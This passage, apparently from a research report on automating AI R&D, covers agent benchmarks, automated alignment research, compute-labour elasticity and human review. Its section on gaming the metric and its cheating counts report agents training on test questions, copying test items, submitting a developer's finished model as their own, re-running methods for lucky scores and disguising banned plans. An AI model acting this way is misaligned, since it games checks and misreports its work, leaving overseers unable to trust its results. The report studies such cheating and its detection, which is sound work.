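Researchers have since tried to improve the agents' working methods, for example by giving them explicit steps for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo produces many post-training tasks that developers can use to train the agents' underlying models. If this training works, agents' later scores may partly reflect practice on similar tasks.

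### Gaming the metric

Agents also raise their scores by breaking the rules. Rank and colleagues used another language model as a judge to inspect each run. If it found cheating, they replaced the run's score with that of the untrained model. In one round of new evaluations, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs.

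MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of the science test ten times in its training data. Opus 4.6 copied programming questions into its training data. In one case, it added a suffix to the function names but left the logic and test cases unchanged. After several failed attempts at fine-tuning, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own.

Some violations look more like mistakes than attempts to deceive. Two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules banned it from using OpenAI's service to write training data. About four and a half hours later, it used the service to do that. The team thinks the rule was probably no longer in the agent's context by then. The same agent often trained on the function-calling test questions, which are in a part of the dataset labelled "train".

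Agents could score well without cheating. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 21.6%, close to Opus 4.6, and the judge never flagged it. But the judge can miss violations or flag honest work, and the benchmark's organisers later had to audit their leaderboard again. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that agents had built training data around test questions, copied the outputs of outside models and submitted finished models in place of the assigned base model.

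That paper also tests whether language models can read the full record of an agent's work and detect cheating, and all the models tested missed many cases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measures how often agents take them, so researchers know in advance where to look. Missed cheating matters more if a developer also uses such tasks for reinforcement learning.

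### Research with a measurable goal

Other tests let agents choose their own hypotheses but still give them a score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents a study in which nine Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that their method recovered:

share recovered = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak supervisor's score, c is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and s is the strong model's score after training with only the weak supervisor's help. If w were 60 and c were 80, recovering 23% of the gap would give an s of 64.6, and recovering 97% would give 79.4.

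Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. That is about ten times the hours the two researchers worked, assuming 40-hour weeks. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Chen and colleagues took a similar approach to ten known alignment failures, such as deception, invented claims and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) had already built an agent that reduced several such failures through fine-tuning. In the newer study, five Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed method was used to train a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. The agents could not see the test questions or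 copy answers from a stronger model.

Each method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The team combined these scores with a geometric mean to discourage methods that fix only part of the problem. For example, closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%.

For all ten failures, the leading methods beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. Methods the team then selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

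For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method did better on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

However, the researchers had to submit an idea without testing and revising it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On a single benchmark of about 200 questions, chance alone could put the best of 150 equally good methods about 9 points above their average, if their errors were independent. Using several benchmarks reduces this effect, and the hidden tests show that the improvements were real, but the measured margin over the researchers probably overstates the agents' advantage.

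The study also tested whether the agents needed a person to choose a starting direction. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose for themselves. Agents in both groups could read the published literature, so the result doesn't show that they could do without any human ideas.

In the detailed results, scores for following precise instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of the cases, although Anthropic's summary states that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. The team's check disqualified a method only if the drop was too large to be explained by chance, which with 200 prompts meant roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot establish that capabilities are unchanged.

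The team also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, some of which involved more than one kind. In 26 attempts, the agent re-ran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10 it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in 8 it tried to disguise a banned plan. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the team reported as its best.

### Research without a score

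Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to answer each question and write a paper. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

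The agents did nearly all the engineering alone. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing servers and produced complete papers, though people had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but did not start again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

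The team repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent instead used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses. It found a more realistic dataset but made no original contribution either.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They had also spent months on their own answers, which could have affected what they considered a good approach. Some of the project's leaders are publicly sceptical that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

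Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary blind review, with better results. One of three papers from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers also disagree so often that, in two experiments at NeurIPS, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

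Having a score probably explains much of the gap between these results and those of the nine-agent study. With a reliable number after every trial, an agent can tell that an idea has failed and try another without much judgement. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether a negative result meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too weak. The studies also differed in their problems, models and budgets, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the score.

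### Choosing the next research step

Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement more directly, using records of its researchers' work with Claude. It found 129 moments when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as a crashing training run, took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

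Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the rise is probably not due to chance. Newer models therefore seem better at spotting a promising next step when a person has missed one.

The test does not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because it includes only moments when the person had chosen poorly. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If one in five of a researcher's decisions were weak, and the rates from both sets of moments held, Mythos Preview would suggest a better step about 29% of the time overall.

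A model with that record could still be useful as a second opinion if someone could recognise the better suggestions. The test does not measure whether people or models can do this. And the judge, another Claude model, compared the proposals rather than the results of carrying them out.

### From small tests to full-scale runs

Agents do best in tests that allow many cheap attempts. The table compares three of these tests with a real pre-training run.

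| Work | Chips per attempt | Time | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 1 | 5 minutes each | About 100 a night |
| Chen and colleagues, one alignment failure | 1 | About 30 minutes of training each | About 150 |
| PostTrainBench, one task | 1 | Up to 10 hours in total | Often several versions |
| Olmo 3 pre-training, 32 billion parameters | Up to 1,024 | About 45 days | 1 |

At $2 per chip-hour, 150 attempts at Olmo 3's pre-training would cost about $290 million. An agent working on a full-scale run therefore has to experiment on smaller models. A change that helps a small model can hurt a large one, so the agent also has to decide which small-model results to trust. Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled this kind of decision badly.

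A single-chip test also leaves out much of the work of a large run, such as finding a faulty server among thousands or correcting uneven routing between experts. One benchmark cannot represent everything a developer wants from a model. For example, the loss of instruction-following ability in Chen and colleagues' study would matter a great deal in a commercial product, even though the result passed the team's check.

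Post-training may carry over more easily than pre-training, because developers can try many small datasets on one large checkpoint. Besides the Opus 4.8 experiment, Chen and colleagues ran week-long searches directly on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together. OpenAI also claims that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this contribution.

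## What limits the speed-up and where human effort is likely to stay

Four properties of a task help predict how easily a developer can hand it to an AI agent: how soon results come back, how much each trial costs, how well the score measures what the developer wants, and how serious a mistake would be.

### The stages compared

The table applies these properties to work at each stage, using runs described earlier. It assumes $2 per chip-hour and, where the developer reported no chip-hours, 40% utilization.

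| Work | Time to a result | Cost of one trial | What the score can miss | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a pre-training data mixture on a tiny model | Under an hour on one chip | About $1 | Whether the result holds at full size | A weaker base model, noticed late |
| Recipe ablation, 1 billion parameters | 1.5 days on 8 chips | About $580 | Gains that disappear at scale | Small if found before the main run |
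| Main pre-training run, Olmo 3 (32 billion) | About 45 days | About $2 million | How the model responds to post-training | Part or all of the run |
| Mid-training trial, 8 billion parameters | About 10 hours on 32 chips | About $670 | Gains that appear only after RL | Repeating the stage from a saved checkpoint |
| Fine-tuning trial on a small model | About 30 minutes on one chip | About $1 | Damage to untested skills | Starting again from the base model |
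| Large RL run, Reflection's Beam | 4 weeks | At least $14 million | Rewards earned without the intended work | Lost training, or habits that pass to the next model |

Tasks within one stage can differ more than the stages do. Pre-training includes both the one-dollar data trial and the $2 million run.

Even when an agent is equally good at two tasks, the cost of a mistake affects whether its work is worth checking. Suppose an agent chooses wrongly 10% of the time and each wrong choice wastes the whole trial. For a $580 ablation, the expected loss is $58. A researcher on $350,000 a year costs about $175 an hour, so checking the agent's choice is worthwhile only if it takes less than 20 minutes. For the Olmo run, the expected loss is about $200,000, which would pay for more than 1,100 hours of checking. A developer with this agent would let it run ablations alone but still have people review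 the launch.

### Post-training: cheap trials and doubtful graders

One argument that post-training will be automated first is that its trials are short and cheap. AI tools can also produce practice tasks in bulk. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One participant, from a frontier company, was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand RL environments, far more than he could have made himself.

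*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds another reason, about data. Better filtering of pre-training text seems to bring a one-time gain, but developers may be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data, with AI systems helping to design the training environments.

The main objection is that every environment needs a grader. Snowflake's audit of public programming tasks found that the grader accepted an incorrect fix for nearly a third of them. At that rate, about 300 of the thousand environments would reward wrong answers. Other agents could check the graders, but they may miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the graders. When a task has no single right answer, someone also has to decide what counts as a good one.

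Post-training trials use little compute only when the model is small or the run is short, and Reflection's main RL run took longer than many pre-training runs. The case for automating post-training is therefore strongest for building environments, preparing examples and running small trials, and much weaker for choosing rewards and committing thousands of chips to a long run.

### Pre-training: clear scores and rare decisions

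Much of the engineering in pre-training is easy to score. Tests can show whether new training code runs faster and gives the same results. The loss on unseen text is also hard to game, provided the text really is unseen. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as making models more efficient to run, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test.

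They also expect temporary "growth spurts", which end when code nears its maximum efficiency or when progress stalls on whatever the agents don't improve. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute use falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles.

Launch decisions are different because a developer makes so few of them. An agent that launches one main run a year gets one result a year to learn from, and nobody finds out how the alternatives would have turned out. Monitoring falls in between. Restarting a failed server is routine, but Chan and colleagues note in their paper on measuring automation that large runs also need rules of thumb and improvised interventions. They found little data on how well AI handles these.

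### What researchers expected in 2024

Predictions made before coding agents were common offer a check on this comparison. For *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and which parts AI might take over.

| Expected difficulty | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Writing prototype code, debugging, monitoring runs | Often repetitive or easy to check |
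| Unclear | Detailed planning, performance engineering, organising training across many chips | Mixed views on AI's reasoning and reliability, and many details missing from training data |
| Harder | High-level planning, analysing results | Requires deep reasoning in new situations |

All eight participants expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought agents would write and run experiments from a researcher's description within five years, which they said could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

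The predicted order has held up well, and the pace has exceeded the cautious forecasts. Less than two years after the interviews, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code. Even a sceptical outside estimate of the productivity gain exceeds the 50% limit. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who estimated that labour productivity at Anthropic had risen by about 60%, while staff reported 300%.

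The clearest surprise is performance engineering, which the participants were unsure about but which has become one of the agents' best areas, at least in automatically scored tests. This suggests that how easily a developer can check a task may matter more than how much reasoning it seems to need. However, eight interviews are a small sample, and the participants' forecasts extend another three years.

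### Amdahl's law

One of Owen's participants warned that the share of working hours AI could automate might be a poor guide to its overall effect. Amdahl's law, from computer science, shows one reason. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of the work by a factor of ten. That part now takes 8% of the original total time, and the remaining work still takes 20%. The whole project therefore takes 28% of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the accelerated part took no time, the project would be only five times as fast, because the remaining work would still take 20% of the original time.

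The law also shows why the remaining human work takes up a larger share of the time. The part that AI didn't speed up used to take 20% of the time and now takes 71% (0.20/0.28). If that part is mostly review and decisions, people will feel that they do little else, even though they review no more than before.

Automating more tasks can help more than making AI faster at those it already does. In the example, raising s from 10 to 100 increases the overall speed-up to only 4.8, while keeping s at 10 and raising p from 80% to 95% increases it to 6.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar distinction in its model of research, where better technology both makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

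Waiting for training runs to finish limits how much AI can speed up model development. Suppose a new model takes six months, half of it for the main training run. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, the project would still take 3.3 months, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. They suggest getting around the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training and by making training more efficient, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

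Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a team that can write code ten times as fast may run more experiments instead of finishing the same ones sooner. It can then run short of chips, a limit the law doesn't include.

### Compute as a limit

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, it can be written as

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

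Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (including AI's), and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for fixed compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α).

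If both inputs start at 1 with equal weights and labour then rises tenfold, the gain in output depends on σ. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the bracket is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so output rises to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With σ at 1, output rises to the square root of 10, or about 3.2. With σ at 2, ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.16)², or about 4.3.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
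|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The rows are fairly close at ten times the labour but far apart at 1,000 times, so the modest speed-ups of 2026 are weak evidence of what would happen if developers could run millions of AI researchers. The results also depend on the equal weights, which rest on the unproven assumption that 1% more compute would currently help as much as 1% more labour.

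Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also requires compute. If the elasticity is 1, this implies a weight of about 0.39 on labour. With that weight, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's own estimate of less than twofold.

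### The dispute over the elasticity

The public argument began with estimates from other industries. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a reply from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues that such estimates are a poor guide for several reasons:

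- They measure the effect of more workers and not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of merely average (median estimate).
- They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many thousands.
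- Researchers need experiments and not compute as such, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips.
- Developers can shift towards methods that need less compute, such as smaller experiments or better software around the model.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that efficiency gains don't make more of these experiments possible if developers use the same gains to train stronger models in their largest runs. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so developers as a whole can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the idea that the number of such experiments strictly limits progress. But the number of researchers also grew quickly over that period, which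 could have offset some of the effect of running fewer experiments.

Forethought concludes that σ is probably between about 0.83 and 1, so compute would become a serious limit only late in an acceleration. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year. It presents these as tentative judgements.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at AI companies directly. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so if companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have used much more compute per employee. The basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute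 and labour are strong substitutes.

Their other model uses the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs. Each of these experiments needed more compute as models grew, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

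The available data are not enough to tell which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. Their data therefore contain no real variation in how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, and they warn that their estimate of research compute could be badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. The basic model's result could still hold if the error in the ratio were constant, but a ratio that changed over time would distort the results of both models.

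Newer work has mostly left this question open, and neither of two papers from late 2026 measures the elasticity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) explicitly leaves out limits on experimental compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), which is about verifying limits to AI development, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability.

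### Whether faster research would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model must help research for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people. This lets them avoid estimating the whole production function. In their model, progress keeps accelerating only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

| Quantity | Rough value |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort | 1% |
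| Gain in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Unknown |
| Gain in index points from one unit of growth in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 |

The unknown number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

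Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding agents had little proven benefit. Over 16 points, 9% per point compounds to about a fourfold gain (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is what Anthropic's staff reported. The match is loose, because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and their own productivity, not research effort, which includes compute. If research effort had only doubled, the gain would be about 4% per point.

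The productivity gain from each additional point is probably rising. A gain of 15% per point, compounded over 16 points, would make research more than nine times as productive. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain. That would amount to at least 15% per point only if the company's best internal model scored no more than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

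Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates that each 1% increase in research effort yields 1.2% to 1.9% more progress. If those returns held after full automation and nothing else became a bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1%, the pace of progress would stay constant. Compute could be a bottleneck, though, and Chan, Winter and colleagues consider the evidence on that mixed.

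Adding researchers may also speed up progress less than these calculations imply. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second team making the same discovery adds almost nothing, whereas a second factory making the same product doubles output. A million AI researchers would therefore need a million different useful tasks to avoid duplicating each other's work.

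Training compute could limit progress too. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements to algorithms worked best in large training runs. If compute stopped growing, agents might discover methods that need larger runs than anyone could carry out. However, researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With fixed compute, they would have looked for different methods.

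Whether an acceleration is visible depends on the measure. Todd cites an estimate that converts Anthropic's internal scores to Epoch AI's index and places Mythos on the existing trend. According to a reader's comment on his essay, the technology writer Ramez Naam made such a conversion. On Anthropic's own version of the index, however, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought this was more likely to reflect chance or an unusually large training run than AI speeding up research. His essay predates METR's assessment, which attributed most of the later acceleration to AI.

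### Review, priorities and research taste

OpenAI and Anthropic say that people still make most of their research decisions. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on metrics, expect human work to shift towards checking that agents have designed and run experiments correctly.

Automation could make this checking harder. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per day than people do. People who no longer write the code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to find its faults. If each important decision leads to a bigger jump in capability, a missed error matters more.

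There are reasons to expect the opposite. Agents log nearly everything they do, and developers can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept for themselves. Better agents may make fewer mistakes, and AI reviewers can do some of the extra reviewing, though Anthropic's AI reviewer missed most of the past bugs it was tested on.

Review will become a bottleneck only if developers insist on it. Chan and colleagues distinguish the ability to oversee research from the oversight that actually happens, since a company can skip reviews to save time or money. A developer under competitive pressure might remove the bottleneck by approving work that nobody has properly checked. Human effort could therefore decline before agents are reliable enough to replace it.

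The evidence on research taste is more mixed than the companies' division of labour suggests. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both the ideas and the execution. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents started with reasonable ideas but tested them badly.

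Research taste includes several skills that AI may acquire at different times. Developers can use a known benchmark to score how well a model chooses between two ideas, and train it to choose better. They have no quick way to score how well it decides which question matters, or whether a negative result reflects a bad idea or a weak experiment. Owen's participants said high-level planning took up relatively little of their time but was crucial to a project's productivity. Automating it would therefore save few hours but could still change the results a great deal.

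### Why the experts disagree

CSET's workshop found that people with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different pictures of how automation works. In one, each improvement helps AI automate more research, and progress either keeps compounding or fades because further gains become too hard. In another, Amdahl's law applies, so a few tasks that are hard to automate limit overall progress. In a third, the "expanding pie", automation keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so progress may be very fast while researchers remain central.

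New evidence may not settle whether progress will be fast or slow, because people on each side can explain away results that seem to contradict them. If someone who expects slow progress points to a model's trouble with a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can blame the surrounding software and say engineers will soon fix it. When agents automate more tasks, sceptics can say those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

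Toner and colleagues describe research work as a ladder with four rungs: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting strategy. The time agents take to climb each rung could indicate when they will reach the next. In January 2026, the team knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy. If people keep having to take on new kinds of tasks after agents master the old ones, that would support the expanding pie view.

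### Which work is likely to go next

Dated forecasts are uncertain and rarely distinguish training stages. Chan, Winter and colleagues report some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that, after full automation, AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

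The properties of the tasks are a better guide to which will be automated first. Agents are likely to do more of the work of recovering from familiar faults, building environments with testable outcomes, and searching for data mixtures on small models. Each of these tasks can be attempted many times, and a developer can limit the damage from a bad attempt. Automation of fault recovery will probably advance unevenly, because an agent can safely replace a server but may do great harm by rolling back a healthy run.

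Judging which results from small experiments will hold at full scale is harder to automate, because checking each judgement requires a large training run. But developers can collect the outcomes over several model generations and use them to train or test agents. A company with hundreds of past scaling experiments may therefore automate this judgement sooner than one with a handful.

Decisions about what to reward, when to launch a training run and whether to release a model will probably stay with people longest. More capable agents will give better advice on all three, and people may come to follow it almost every time. But someone will still have to answer for a failed run or a harmful release, which gives developers a reason to keep a person in charge even if an agent has a better record.
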